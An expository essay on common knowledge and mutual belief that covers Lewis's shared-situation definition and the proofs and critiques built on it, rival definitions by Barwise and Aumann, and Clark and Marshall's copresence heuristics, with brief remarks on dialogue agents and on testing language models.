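# Common Knowledge from Shared Situations, and Graded Mutual Belief Between Agents

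## What common knowledge is, and why agents need a model of it

In philosophy, game theory and the study of dialogue, a fact is usually called common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's book *Meaning* (1972). Two people sit facing each other across a table with a candle on it. Each sees the candle and sees the other looking at it. They share something more than their separate sightings of the candle, but it is difficult to define what else they share.

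Peacocke (2002), in *Joint Attention*, imagines two people on either side of a thick pane of glass. Each wrongly believes that the glass is a one-way mirror and that only he can see through it. Both watch an animal off to one side, and each sees that the other is watching it too. Yet nothing is in the open between them, because each thinks the other cannot see him.

The people at the table can go further. Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), call them Ann and Bob and spell out the steps from Ann's side. Ann sees the candle, so she knows it is there. She also sees Bob looking at it, assumes that he is paying attention and reasons as she does, and concludes that he knows it is there. Bob is in the same position, so he will have reached the same conclusion about her, and Ann can therefore conclude that Bob knows that she knows. Bob can draw that conclusion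 about Ann too, which gives her another step, and nothing in the scene ends the sequence.

Let $E^1(p)$ mean that everyone in the group believes p, which is called shared belief, and let $E^{n+1}(p)$ mean that everyone in the group believes $E^n(p)$. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) defines the group as having common belief in p when $E^n(p)$ holds for every n. Replacing "believes" with "knows" gives the definition of common knowledge, which requires p to be true.

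The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses a classroom example to show the difference between everyone knowing something and its being common knowledge. Every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Then one of them says it aloud. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, and that they know she knows.

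### Why coordination and conversation seem to need it

The economist Thomas Schelling described a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will go, so each has to guess what the other is guessing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, both love cappuccino and they meet at the coffee bar. Sharing a taste is not enough, because if he thought she didn't know he liked cappuccino, he would have no reason to expect her at the bar, however much she liked it herself. The philosopher David Lewis built his theory of convention on problems like this, and he counted language as a convention.

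Clark and Marshall give a series of conversational examples about a cinema. In the morning, Ann and Bob read in the early paper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy that night. The late edition prints a correction. Ann later asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, meaning *Monkey Business*.

If only Ann has seen the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film. Suppose instead that Bob has also seen it, and Ann knows this from the red circle he drew around it, but he cannot tell that she has looked. He will still take her to mean *A Day at the Races*. Now suppose that Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and then watches, unnoticed, while Bob finds her mark. Both know the right film, and Bob knows that Ann knows. But he believes that she thinks he is still going by the early edition, so he may decide that she means the film listed there. Clark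 and Marshall show how to construct a further case in which the reference may fail, for any finite number of levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge.

The first two or three cases are convincing, but the later ones are less so because it is hard to have firm intuitions about them. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, examines a similar series in which a professor whispers ever more complicated secrets to each student, and suggests that readers may deny the openness simply because they doubt that anyone could follow the whispers. Lederman also doubts that people would still fail to coordinate in the four-hundredth case of such a series. Clark and Marshall note that in real conversation, Ann can guess, see Bob look puzzled, and repair what she said.

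Even so, the early cases are enough to cause problems for anyone building an artificial conversation partner. A program that plans a task with a person has to choose what to say, leave out and repeat, and the right choice depends on what the person already believes and takes to be settled. The question of who knows what comes up constantly, except in very small worlds like those of early systems, which could therefore do without a model of the person's beliefs. Clark and Marshall observe that in Terry Winograd's language-understanding program of 1972, the person giving orders to a simulated robot knew everything the robot knew, so the question could not arise.

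### Finite minds and closed minds

Two difficulties motivate work on common knowledge. The first is that nobody goes through infinitely many beliefs. Even over the first few levels, the number of statements grows quickly. Level n has one statement for every chain of n names, so two people need 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 statements for four levels. The psychologist Herbert Clark, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the four-level total as 340 for four people and over 11,000 for ten.

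People are also bad at thinking about such statements one at a time. Clark and Marshall say that people easily lose track of anything beyond the fourth level. They cite a study in which no more than half of the twelve-year-olds could cope with one person thinking about another's thoughts about the first, although children of six to eight use phrases like "the movie" competently. They admit that this evidence is only suggestive, since the study asked children to talk explicitly about nested thoughts.

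Wilby (2010), in *The simplicity of mutual knowledge*, objects that if people work out only two or three levels, the levels are pointless, because whichever one we choose either does nothing to secure openness or needs the next one above it. Lederman instead denies that infinity is a problem in itself. For every number n above zero, Lederman believes that no one has ever seen Santa Claus exactly n times, and holding these infinitely many beliefs takes no effort.

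But the Santa Claus beliefs all come from a single simple belief, that no one has ever seen Santa Claus. Lederman asks what the corresponding simple belief would be for the candle, which seems the better way to put the difficulty. An account of common knowledge needs something finite that a person can grasp and from which the levels follow, and Lewis proposed the shared situation itself.

The other difficulty is that nobody can inspect another's mind. Ann can see Bob's eyes and which way his head is turned, but not whether he notices the candle. Seemann (2024), in *Joint Attention as the Base of Common Knowledge and Collective Intentionality*, raises this against Schiffer's account, which starts from two "normal" people with working senses and ordinary intelligence. Ann can only infer that Bob is normal. If he is blind, she will reasonably but wrongly believe that they both know about the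 candle.

Clark and Marshall describe the resulting trade-off, in which Ann must make stronger assumptions when her evidence is weaker. If she and Bob look at the candle together, she has strong evidence and needs to assume little. If she only learns that Bob is an educated American, she has to assume a good deal before she can treat a fact of American history as known to them both. The computational linguist Marilyn Walker starts from the same limitation in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* (1996). Her agent infers what is mutual from its partner's outward behaviour, and what the partner does next can defeat any of these inferences.

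### Some basic concepts

Having *reason to believe* something is different from believing it. Someone who hears rain on the roof has reason to believe that the washing on the line is getting wet, but she may be absorbed in a book and never form the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) classes reasons to believe as normative, because they concern what a person is entitled to believe, and sometimes ought to. Lewis built his series out of reasons to believe, so it can be endless without requiring anyone to hold infinitely many beliefs. People may form the actual beliefs for the first few levels and stop when the effort becomes too great. Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, since what people have reason to believe may be false.

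A *default inference* is a conclusion that someone draws because they have no evidence against it. A woman leaves a note for her flatmate on the kitchen table. In the evening the note is gone, and she concludes that he has read it. When she later finds it under the fridge, where a draught has blown it, she withdraws the conclusion, though it was sensible when she drew it. Most of what people assume about one another's beliefs rests on default inferences.

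*Common ground* is what the participants in a conversation take to be mutually believed or accepted at a given moment. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow, they have the same information without knowing that they do. If she sends one email to both, her visit becomes part of their common ground. Common ground usually consists of beliefs, but Stalnaker allows for exceptions, as when people assume something for the sake of argument or keep up a pretence that they all recognise as one.

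*Logical omniscience* means believing everything that follows from what one believes. No real person does this. For example, a diner who has read every price on the bill does not yet know the total. Yet believers in the standard formal models are logically omniscient, because a person in them believes whatever is true in every possible world that the person has not ruled out. A theorem of mathematics is true in every possible world, so everyone in such a model believes Pythagoras's theorem.

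The idealisation also applies to groups. Stalnaker describes two Californians in a room when the lights go out. It immediately becomes common belief that the power has failed. If they already commonly believed that the clocks stop in a power cut, it also becomes common belief that the clocks have stopped. Stalnaker claims this only for obvious consequences, but the formal model cannot distinguish these from other consequences.

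Authors use the word "mutual" in two senses. In present-day game theory and logic, a fact is mutual knowledge when each person knows it, like the instructor's lateness before anyone spoke. Schiffer used "mutual knowledge" for the entire endless series, and Clark and Marshall followed him because they found his term clearer than Lewis's. Research on dialogue inherited this stronger sense, in which a mutual belief is one that people share and take themselves to share. The claim that "mutual knowledge is not enough for coordination" may therefore be widely accepted in one literature and contradict the main thesis of another.

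### Where the ideas come from

David Hume remarked in 1740 that people who act together must know what to expect of one another, but the first full philosophical analysis was Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which derives the endless series from a situation that meets three conditions. Clark and Marshall brought the idea into the psychology of language in 1981. In 1988 the logician Jon Barwise compared it with rival accounts and explained precisely how a situation can include people's awareness of that same situation. Walker built working models of dialogue on the idea between 1992 and 1996, and presents her model as a computational version of Lewis's. Her models also draw on separate work on degrees of belief. Paul Cohen proposed in 1985 that a reasoning program should record its grounds for a belief, which he called endorsements, instead of using a numerical probability. Julia Galliers applied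 the proposal in 1990 to agents that revise their beliefs when another agent tells them something.

### What different kinds of evidence can tell us

A proof can show that the endless series follows from some finite starting point, but not that two people at a table ever satisfy its premises, and much of the dispute over common knowledge is about the premises. Recorded conversations show what people do when they accept, question or ignore a remark, which proofs leave out. The analyst still has to infer people's beliefs from their words, just as Ann does.

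Simulation removes this obstacle, since the programmer can read off what each agent believes and can change its memory or its habits of speech one at a time. But the results describe agents the programmer designed, and experiments are needed to find out whether people resemble them. In these experiments, a researcher controls what each partner has seen and observes what they then say or choose. In a simple version, Clark and Marshall asked people what a speaker meant in scenarios like the cinema cases. People found it harder to answer as the scenarios grew more complex, which fits the view that they do not normally work through the levels one by one.

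Tests of language models resemble these experiments, but a model may give the right answer either because it has kept track of what its partner has seen or because its training text contained many similar stories with the same ending. A single score does not distinguish between the two. A better test varies the story so that the familiar ending becomes wrong, though the result still holds only for one model at one date.

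## Lewis's definition and the proof that a shared situation is enough

Lewis introduces his definition with the example of an appointment. Two people, whom we can again call Ann and Bob, are talking, but Bob has to leave before they finish, so he says he will return to the same place tomorrow. Ann will expect him to return, he will expect her to expect it, and she will expect him to expect her to expect it. Lewis wanted to know what premises justify these expectations, and he found them in the situation itself.

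On page 56 of *Convention*, he defines a proposition p as common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs A holds and meets three conditions:

1. Everyone in the group has reason to believe that A holds.
2. A indicates to each of them that they all have reason to believe that A holds.
3. A indicates to each of them that p.

A state of affairs *indicates* p to someone if having reason to believe that it holds would thereby give that person reason to believe p. Lewis calls a state of affairs that meets all three conditions a "basis for common knowledge". A plainer name for it is "shared situation".

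*Frames, reasoning, and the emergence of conventions* (Campigotto, 2020) applies the conditions to the appointment. A is the whole episode, including Bob's parting words. Ann and Bob both took part, so both have reason to believe it happened. Each saw the other take part, so the episode indicates to each that the other has reason to believe it happened. It also indicates to both that Bob will return.

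Bob may still miss his train. If he does, p was false and so nobody knew it, although it was common knowledge by Lewis's definition. Lewis came to regret the name for this reason, as he wrote in a footnote to "Truth in Fiction" (1978). Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, considers "common reason to believe" a better name.

### From three conditions to an endless series

Let $R_i(p)$ mean that person i has reason to believe p, and let $\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, p)$ mean that A indicates p to i. For all members i and j of the group, the conditions are then:

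- C1: $R_i(A)$
- C2: $\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, R_j(A))$
- C3: $\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, p)$

Lewis's argument uses two rules, which apply to p and also to more complicated propositions q, such as "Bob has reason to believe p". One is detachment, or D. If A indicates q to i, and i has reason to believe that A holds, then i has reason to believe q. The other rule, S, goes up a level:

$$\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, R_j(A)) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Ind}_i(A, q) \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{Ind}_i(A, R_j(q))$$

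Suppose A indicates to Ann both that Bob has reason to believe A and that q. Then A also indicates to Ann that Bob has reason to believe q. With these rules, proving the first three levels takes six lines.

| Line | Statement, for all i, j and k in the group | From |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, p)$ | C3 |
| 2 | $R_i(p)$ | C1, line 1, D |
| 3 | $\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, R_j(p))$ | C2, line 1, S |
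| 4 | $R_i(R_j(p))$ | C1, line 3, D |
| 5 | $\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, R_j(R_k(p)))$ | C2, line 3, S |
| 6 | $R_i(R_j(R_k(p)))$ | C1, line 5, D |

By line 2, Ann has reason to believe that Bob will return. By line 4, Bob has reason to believe that she has reason to believe it, so he can expect her to be waiting. By line 6, Ann has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe that she has reason to believe he will return. Line 5 follows because line 3 is true of every pair of people, so we can replace j with k in line 3 and use $R_k(p)$ as q in rule S.

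Lewis gave only the first few steps of the proof, and Vromen completes it by induction. If A indicates some q to everyone, then by C2 and S it also indicates to everyone that each of them has reason to believe q. By C1 and D, everyone has reason to believe whatever A indicates to everyone. Starting from p and repeating the first step therefore gives every level.

The series is, in Lewis's words, "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning", so Ann and Bob need not work through it.

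### The step Lewis did not prove

Rule D follows from the definition of "indicates", but rule S does not. By C3, the episode indicates to Ann that Bob will return. By C2, it indicates to her that Bob has reason to believe the episode happened. Neither condition concerns what Bob would conclude from the episode.

Lewis recognized this gap. He wrote that what a state of affairs indicates to a person depends on that person's background information and inductive standards. Inductive standards are the ways a person draws conclusions that go beyond the evidence, such as which past regularities they expect to continue. He therefore assumed that the group's members have reason to believe they share the same standards and information, at least closely enough for A to indicate the same things to all of them. He offered no formal proof that S follows, so Vromen treats S as an axiom of Lewis's argument.

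Suppose that two strangers, Carol and Dan, are standing on a harbour wall under a sky full of thin, streaky cloud. Carol expects rain because her father, a fisherman, taught her that such clouds bring it. Dan expects rain because he once took a course in meteorology. Neither has any reason to think that a stranger would know how to predict rain from the clouds.

All three of Lewis's conditions hold. Carol and Dan both have reason to believe that the clouds are there, the clouds are plainly visible to both, and they indicate rain to both. But neither has reason to believe that the other has reason to expect rain. The series stops at line 2 because rule S fails.

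The series can also stop later. Suppose a friend privately tells Carol about Dan's course, and privately tells Dan about Carol's father. Now each has reason to believe that the other has reason to expect rain, which gives the second level. Carol still has no reason to believe that Dan knows about her father, so the third level fails. For the series to continue, the background information that people have reason to think they share must include what they know about one another. Lewis's assumption is broad enough to cover this, so it can support endlessly many levels, but it is also much stronger than it first appears.

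People with the same background information can still have different inductive standards. Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, discusses one of Lewis's examples. In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis lived, the telephone company used to cut off local calls without warning after three minutes, and by convention the original caller rang back. Every past call fits both the rule "the caller rings back" and the rule "the caller rings back until today, and from then on waits". A caller who found the second rule natural would now wait by the telephone, despite having the same experience as everyone else. Lewis's answer is that people happen to notice mostly the same analogies and ignore the rest. This is a claim about human psychology, which a proof about reasons to believe cannot establish.

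Scholars disagree about whether people must actually share their standards or need only have reason to believe that they do. Campigotto quotes Cristina Bicchieri and Peter Vanderschraaf, who both read Lewis as assuming that standards really are shared. Lewis's wording requires only that people have reason to believe this, and the harbour case suggests that this reason to believe is what matters. If two meteorologists mistake each other for ignorant tourists, the series stops for them where it stops for Carol and Dan, even though the meteorologists share their standards completely. If the friend had introduced Carol and Dan as people who can both read the sky, the series could have continued, even though they learned to read it in different ways.

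Campigotto develops this into a weaker version of the theorem. Each person has a private view of the situation and a conjecture about how the others view it. The series still follows if each person has reason to believe that the others' views, as that person imagines them, also lead to p. These conjectures may be wrong. In Campigotto's historical example, Britain and its American colonies both concluded for decades that they should leave their existing arrangement alone. The colonists regarded self-government as a right acquired by custom, whereas the British regarded it as a privilege that Parliament could withdraw. Until Parliament began taxing the colonies in the 1760s, each side supposed that the other shared its view.

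So the series can exist without the openness that Lewis's examples suggest. *Common Knowledge and Convention* (Sillari, 2008) compares shared inductive standards with Schiffer's requirement that both people be "normal", and Seemann's complaint about that requirement also applies to shared standards. Ann can have excellent reason to believe that Bob reasons as she does and still be mistaken.

### Why "indicates" is more than "if"

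Defining "A indicates p to i" as "if i has reason to believe A, then i has reason to believe p" would be simpler, but too weak. In elementary logic, this "if" is the *material conditional*, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Rule D says that indication implies this conditional, but the conditional doesn't imply indication. Once Ann has reason to believe p, on any grounds, the conditional is true for every A, so under this definition everything would indicate p to her.

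Suppose Ann and Bob are looking at the candle together, and each has heard in confidence that a certain bank has failed. On the material reading, the candle indicates to both of them that the bank has failed. It therefore meets all three of Lewis's conditions, and rule S implies that Ann has reason to believe that Bob also has reason to believe the bank has failed. But the candle gives her no reason to believe this about Bob.

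A material conditional is also true whenever its first part is false, so a state of affairs would indicate everything to anyone who had no reason to believe it held. Vromen gives this objection less weight, because Lewis uses indication only where people have reason to believe A. The word "thereby" in Lewis's definition excludes both results; Ann's reason for believing the bank has failed, for example, does not come from the candle.

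### Three ways to close the gap

In *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, Cubitt and Sugden (2003) reconstruct the argument by giving each person a logic, which they later called a *reasoning scheme*. A scheme consists of propositions the person takes as self-evident, perhaps through observation, and rules, deductive or inductive, for drawing conclusions from them. Ann has reason to believe whatever she can derive within her scheme. A indicates p to her if a rule in her scheme lets her infer p from "A holds".

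They then replace S with two axioms. The first, C4, expresses the assumption about shared standards:

$$\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, q) \;\rightarrow\; R_i(\mathrm{Ind}_j(A, q))$$

If A indicates q to Ann, she has reason to believe that it indicates q to Bob as well. The proof needs this only where q is p itself or a statement that someone has reason to believe p, that someone has reason to believe that someone does, and so on. The second axiom, A6, concerns what Ann can work out about Bob:

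$$\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, R_j(A)) \;\wedge\; R_i(\mathrm{Ind}_j(A, q)) \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{Ind}_i(A, R_j(q))$$

Suppose Ann has reason to believe that Bob's scheme takes him from A to q. Then she can deduce that if he has reason to believe A, he has reason to believe q. So if her own scheme takes her from A to "Bob has reason to believe A", it can also take her to "Bob has reason to believe q".

The two axioms together give S. In the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, C4 turns $\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, p)$ into $R_i(\mathrm{Ind}_j(A, p))$. Axiom A6 combines this with C2 to give $\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, R_j(p))$, which is line 3 of the table. The same two steps produce each later level.

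Dividing the step this way shows what went wrong at the harbour. Carol can reason about Dan as well as A6 requires, but C4 is false of her because she has no reason to believe that the clouds indicate rain to him. The reconstruction makes the argument valid by turning Lewis's remark about shared standards into an explicit premise, but we still have to find out whether that premise is true of any particular group.

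Vromen has two objections. One is that people often seem to have reason to believe two contradictory propositions, but the requirement that a reasoning scheme be consistent rules this out. The standard example is the *Nixon diamond*. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, and Quakers are usually pacifists, which is a reason to believe that he was a pacifist. He was also a Republican, and Republicans tend not to be pacifists, which is a reason to believe that he was not.

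The other objection is that every scheme contains all the rules of valid inference, so everyone has reason to believe every *tautology*, a statement true by its logical form alone. Lewis held that people who are rational enough come to believe what they have reason to believe. It follows that such people believe every tautology that is not too hard to work out, and Vromen doubts that they do.

The first objection depends on what "reason to believe" means. The phrase can mean that a person has some evidence for a proposition, or that the evidence as a whole justifies accepting it. A person can have reason to believe both things about Nixon only in the first sense. Cubitt and Sugden's account fits the second sense, which is also closer to what Ann needs when she decides whether to turn up tomorrow.

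Giacomo Sillari's *A Logical Framework for Convention* (2005) uses possible worlds instead. A person has reason to believe p if p is true in every world consistent with the person's reasons. In Sillari's definition, A indicates p to someone in a given world if, in that world, the person has reason to believe A and the material conditional "if A, then p" is true. Sillari also adopts rule D.

Vromen uses just two worlds to show that these principles contradict each other. In both, an alarm is ringing in Ann's office. In world w, the actual one, there is a fire. In world v, the alarm is for a drill. Ann's reasons don't rule out either world.

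The alarm rings in both w and v, so Ann has reason to believe that it is ringing. There is a fire in w, so "if the alarm is ringing, there is a fire" is true there. By Sillari's definition, the alarm therefore indicates a fire to Ann in w, and by rule D she has reason to believe that there is a fire. But she cannot rule out v, where there is no fire, so by Sillari's own account of reasons she has no reason to believe that there is one.

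The contradiction arises because the link between alarm and fire holds in the actual world, whereas indication should depend on what Ann has reason to think. Vromen sees no obvious way to rewrite the principles. Requiring the conditional to be true in every world that Ann's reasons leave open would block this counterexample. But the proof would still need a premise like C4, because the worlds open to Ann don't determine what Bob has reason to infer.

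Vromen also faults Sillari's proof of the endless series. If the three conditions hold only in the actual world, the proof applies them in other worlds without justification, and if they hold in all worlds, the result is trivial. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, object more generally to reconstructions built from possible worlds, including Sillari's. These models describe what people know or believe but leave out the steps by which they could have reached it, and Cubitt and Sugden regard those steps as the most original part of Lewis's theory.

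Vromen's own repair begins from Lewis's wording. Besides "thereby", Lewis has a remark in parentheses that identifies one reason with another: Bob's reason to believe p *is* his reason to believe that A holds. This suggests that reasons are objects of a sort, which a logic can name and combine. Vromen writes $r :_i p$ for "r is a reason for i to believe p" and adopts a rule from justification logic, a field that grew out of the study of mathematical proofs:

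$$s :_i (p \rightarrow q), \quad t :_i p \;\;\vdash\;\; s \cdot t :_i q$$

Ann heard Bob promise to return, which is her reason t to believe that he promised. She also has a reason s to believe that if he promised, he will return, such as her long experience of him keeping promises. Combining the two gives her a reason $s \cdot t$ to believe that he will return.

In this logic, $R_i(p)$ means that i has at least one reason to believe p, and $\mathrm{Ind}_i(A, p)$ means that i has a reason to believe "if A, then p". Rule D no longer needs a separate assumption, since it follows from the rule for combining reasons. Axiom C4 becomes the claim that if Ann has a reason to believe "if A, then q", she has a reason to believe that Bob has one too. Rule S then takes five lines:

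1. $R_i(A \rightarrow q)$, because A indicates q to i.
2. $R_i(R_j(A \rightarrow q))$, by C4.
3. $R_i(R_j(A) \rightarrow R_j(q))$, because i has a reason to believe that j can combine reasons.
4. $R_i(A \rightarrow R_j(A))$, by C2.
5. $R_i(A \rightarrow R_j(q))$, by joining lines 4 and 3.

The proof needs very little logic. The only tautologies people must have reasons to believe are one for joining two statements with "and" and one for chaining two conditionals. They must also have a reason to believe that others can combine their reasons.

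Vromen's logic allows for the Nixon diamond, but with a somewhat awkward consequence. Vromen proves that someone with a reason to believe p and a reason to believe q also has a reason to believe "p and q". So a person with both reasons about Nixon has a reason to believe that Nixon both was and was not a pacifist. In a standard logic, this would commit the person to believing everything else, but Vromen's logic is weak enough to avoid that.

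The proof can also give people common reason to believe contradictory conclusions. If a speaker tells an audience that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, and everyone draws on the same generalisations about Quakers and Republicans, the audience can have common reason to believe that he is a pacifist and common reason to believe that he is not. People who have to act together need to know which reason is stronger. This requires some ranking of evidence, such as the one Walker adds when she restates Lewis's conditions for artificial agents.

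Reading indication as a reason to believe a conditional raises a further difficulty. Let p be that the bank has failed and A that the candle is on the table. Suppose that Ann has a reason u to believe the tautology "if p, then if A, then p", and a reason t to believe p. By Vromen's rule, $u \cdot t$ is a reason for her to believe that if the candle is on the table, the bank has failed, so on this reading the candle indicates the bank's failure to her after all.

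Vromen does not require people to have reasons to believe this tautology, but anyone who has taken a logic course probably has one. If r is Ann's reason to believe that the candle is there, her new reason to believe that the bank has failed is $(u \cdot t) \cdot r$. It contains r, but r contributes nothing to it, so Vromen has not fully captured "thereby". C4 is false here because Ann has no reason to think that Bob accepts any conditional linking the candle to the bank, so the theorem still holds.

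The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a proof that uses knowledge instead of reasons to believe, and it justifies the same step by assuming that the agents are "symmetric reasoners". Apart from Sillari's, each of these proofs assumes that people can expect one another to draw the same conclusions from the situation. They differ mainly in how they explain what a reason is.

### Lewis's conditions since 2023

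More recent authors have worked more on changing Lewis's conditions or finding new uses for them than on repairing his proof. Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, says Lewis is unclear about his extra assumptions and tries to avoid them as far as possible. The motivating problem is about scientists in separate laboratories who all want to reach the same verdict on a hypothesis without accepting a false one. They cannot communicate, and each can retract a conclusion only a limited number of times.

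Here a person's inductive standard is the number of changes of mind she will tolerate. She has inductive reason to believe something if, having accepted it on true evidence, she can eventually settle whether it is true without exceeding that number or changing her mind more often than necessary. A state of affairs W indicates p to her if W, together with any true evidence that gives her inductive reason to believe W, logically entails p.

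Namachivayam then strengthens Lewis's conditions. Lewis requires W to indicate to everyone that they all have reason to believe W. Namachivayam also requires W to indicate to everyone that it indicates p to everyone, to indicate this to everyone, and so on. The clouds at the harbour fail the first of the added conditions, so the definition correctly excludes them. But the list of conditions is now infinite, and much of what Lewis hoped to derive from a finite list is now part of the definition.

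Namachivayam finds Lewis too strict in another respect. Lewis requires a single state of affairs to support the whole series, although people could have a different reason at each level. Namachivayam drops this requirement and looks for the weakest proposition that entails p and that everyone can come to know whenever it is true. On this definition, unlike Lewis's, what is common knowledge cannot be false.

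Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, cite Vromen's proof but use Cubitt and Sugden's version of the conditions to answer a puzzle of Lederman's. In the puzzle, two ideal reasoners look at the same sailboat in full view of each other. Its mast is 300 cm tall, and it seems completely public between them that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Yet each knows that judgements by eye are slightly inexact, so each must allow that the mast may look a little shorter to the other, who would then have to allow that it may look shorter still to the first. After enough of these steps, the height falls below 100 cm. The two therefore lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, if common knowledge means that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

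Bozdag and Roy reply that a person can have reason to believe something without being able to rule out the opposite. The viewers' doubts about each other's eyesight therefore break the series of knowledge but not the series of reasons. Bozdag and Roy prove that this combination is possible by constructing a formal model of it. However, they assume that the viewers' clear view of the boat and of each other provides a shared situation, and their model does not represent Lewis's conditions explicitly.

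## Rival definitions, and whether common knowledge can be reached at all

Lewis defined common knowledge by the situation that gives rise to it. In 1988, Barwise compared this definition with two others. One is the endless series in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The other describes a single state that includes people's awareness of that same state.

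### Three definitions compared

Logicians call a state of this self-including kind a *fixed point*. If C is the state in which p is common knowledge, and $E^1$ means that everyone knows something, then:

$$C = E^1(p \wedge C)$$

In other words, C is the state in which everyone knows both p and C. (C has to be the weakest such state, because an impossible state also satisfies the equation.) Everyone knows C, and C includes everyone's knowing p, so everyone knows that everyone knows p. Repeating this step gives the rest of the series.

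Clark and Marshall illustrate the idea, which they take from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, with a newspaper photograph of a mayor altering the city's accounts. Ann and Bob look at the photograph and at a second picture, which shows them looking at both pictures. The second picture therefore contains a small copy of itself, which contains a smaller copy, and so on. Clark and Marshall add that a shorter definition doesn't make Ann's task easier, because to check that C holds she has to check that Bob knows C, which again requires her to check every level.

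Ordinary set theory forbids a set from being a member of itself. To model states that include themselves, Barwise used a different set theory that allows it.

Barwise concluded that no two of the three definitions are equivalent. The fixed point implies the series, but the series implies the fixed point only for people who can combine infinitely many pieces of knowledge. A ticket inspector who has checked every passenger knows of each ticket that it is valid, but to know that all the tickets are valid, she must also know that she has missed nobody. Similarly, someone could know each level of the series without knowing that all of them hold. He thought the assumptions that would remove this difference are false of knowledge. They are less implausible, at least in finite situations, if we ask only what information people have and not what they have concluded from it.

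The shared situation can also exist without the fixed point, for example when Ann and Bob meet Lewis's conditions but Bob is too tired to form any belief about Ann. They may also reach the fixed point without any single situation supporting it, if each level rests on a different reason, as Namachivayam allows.

Barwise preferred the fixed point as an account of what common knowledge is, but he thought the shared situation helped explain how people use it. Neither the series nor the fixed point explains how anyone comes to have common knowledge, which is a more pressing question for someone building an artificial conversation partner than what common knowledge is.

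### Aumann's partitions

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge in a way that makes it easy to calculate. Suppose someone rolls a four-sided die under a cup. Ann learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is 1, 4, or one of the middle numbers (2 or 3). Each knows what sort of information the other gets.

We can group together the numbers that a person cannot tell apart. These groups, or cells, make up the person's *partition*:

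- Ann: {1, 2} and {3, 4}
- Bob: {1}, {2, 3} and {4}

A person knows a fact if it is true throughout the cell that contains the actual number. Suppose the die shows 1, and let p be the fact that the number is not 4. Ann has heard "low" and Bob has heard "1", so both know p. Each also knows that the other knows p. Ann thinks the number may be 2, but Bob would know p then too.

At the next level, Ann does not know that Bob knows that she knows p. If the number were 2, Bob would think it might be 3. If it were 3, Ann would have heard "high" and could not rule out 4.

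Aumann's test does all this at once. We start at the actual number, move to any number in the same cell of either person's partition, and repeat. From 1 we can reach 2 through Ann's cell, then 3 through Bob's and 4 through Ann's. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true at every number we can reach. Since p is false at 4, it is not common knowledge. In Aumann's terms, the reachable numbers form a cell of the *meet*, the finest partition that never separates two numbers that either person's partition puts together.

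Now suppose that Bob can see the die, and both know that he can. From 1, we can reach only 2, so p is common knowledge. Ann no longer has to consider that Bob might be wondering whether the number is 3. Bob has learned nothing new about the die, since he already knew that the number was 1.

The set {1, 2} has become *self-evident*, meaning that whenever the number is in the set, everyone knows that it is. In this model, p is common knowledge exactly when some self-evident fact holds and implies p. The self-evident fact plays much the same role as Lewis's shared situation. Sillari notes in *Common Knowledge and Convention* that Aumann's definition is also equivalent to the fixed-point definition.

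The definitions coincide here because the model idealises people as logically omniscient and assumes that everyone knows everyone else's partition. If Ann were unsure what Bob had been told, we would need more states to represent her uncertainty, and Bob would have to know how those states were partitioned. The model also takes the partitions as given, so it doesn't explain how people come to have them.

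### Clark and Marshall's shortcuts

Clark and Marshall were interested in how people manage in practice. They add a level to their cinema cases by requiring Bob to know the counterpart of whatever Ann must know about the film, and Ann to be sure that he does. In their last case, Bob circles the correction in red and later watches Ann find his mark. He doesn't notice that she sees him in a mirror, so he doesn't know that she knows he saw her, and he may still pick the wrong film.

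Nobody can check infinitely many levels of knowledge, yet people say things like "the movie at the Roxy" without hesitating. Clark and Marshall call this the mutual knowledge paradox.

One solution is to check only a few levels, and this can work better than the cinema cases suggest. Suppose the early edition listed a double bill, *Monkey Business* followed by *A Day at the Races*, and the correction cancels the second film. Ann marks the correction and watches, unnoticed, while Bob finds her mark. When she asks about "the movie", Bob can infer from the singular that she doesn't expect him to have two films in mind, and therefore that she knows he has seen the correction.

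Clark and Marshall accept that people sometimes reason like this, but doubt that they normally do. Their main argument is that Ann has no need to check the levels separately. Her best evidence that Bob knows that she knows which film is on would be that the two of them had looked at the correction together, and this is equally good evidence for every other level.

They therefore propose that people look for a shared situation that meets Lewis's conditions, usually a case of *copresence*, in which Ann, Bob and the thing in question are openly present together. Each kind of evidence needs its own assumptions.

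| Basis | Example | What Ann has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Physical copresence | A candle on the table between them | Bob is attending to it when she is, and is rational |
| Linguistic copresence | A candle that Ann says she bought yesterday | Also that Bob understands her, and can recall what she mentioned |
| Indirect copresence | The wick of that candle | Also that people in their community know that candles have wicks |
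| Community membership | The date of American independence | She and Bob both belong to a community in which everyone knows the date |

Ann must assume that Bob remembers the candle if it is no longer in view, or that he can find it if he hasn't noticed it yet.

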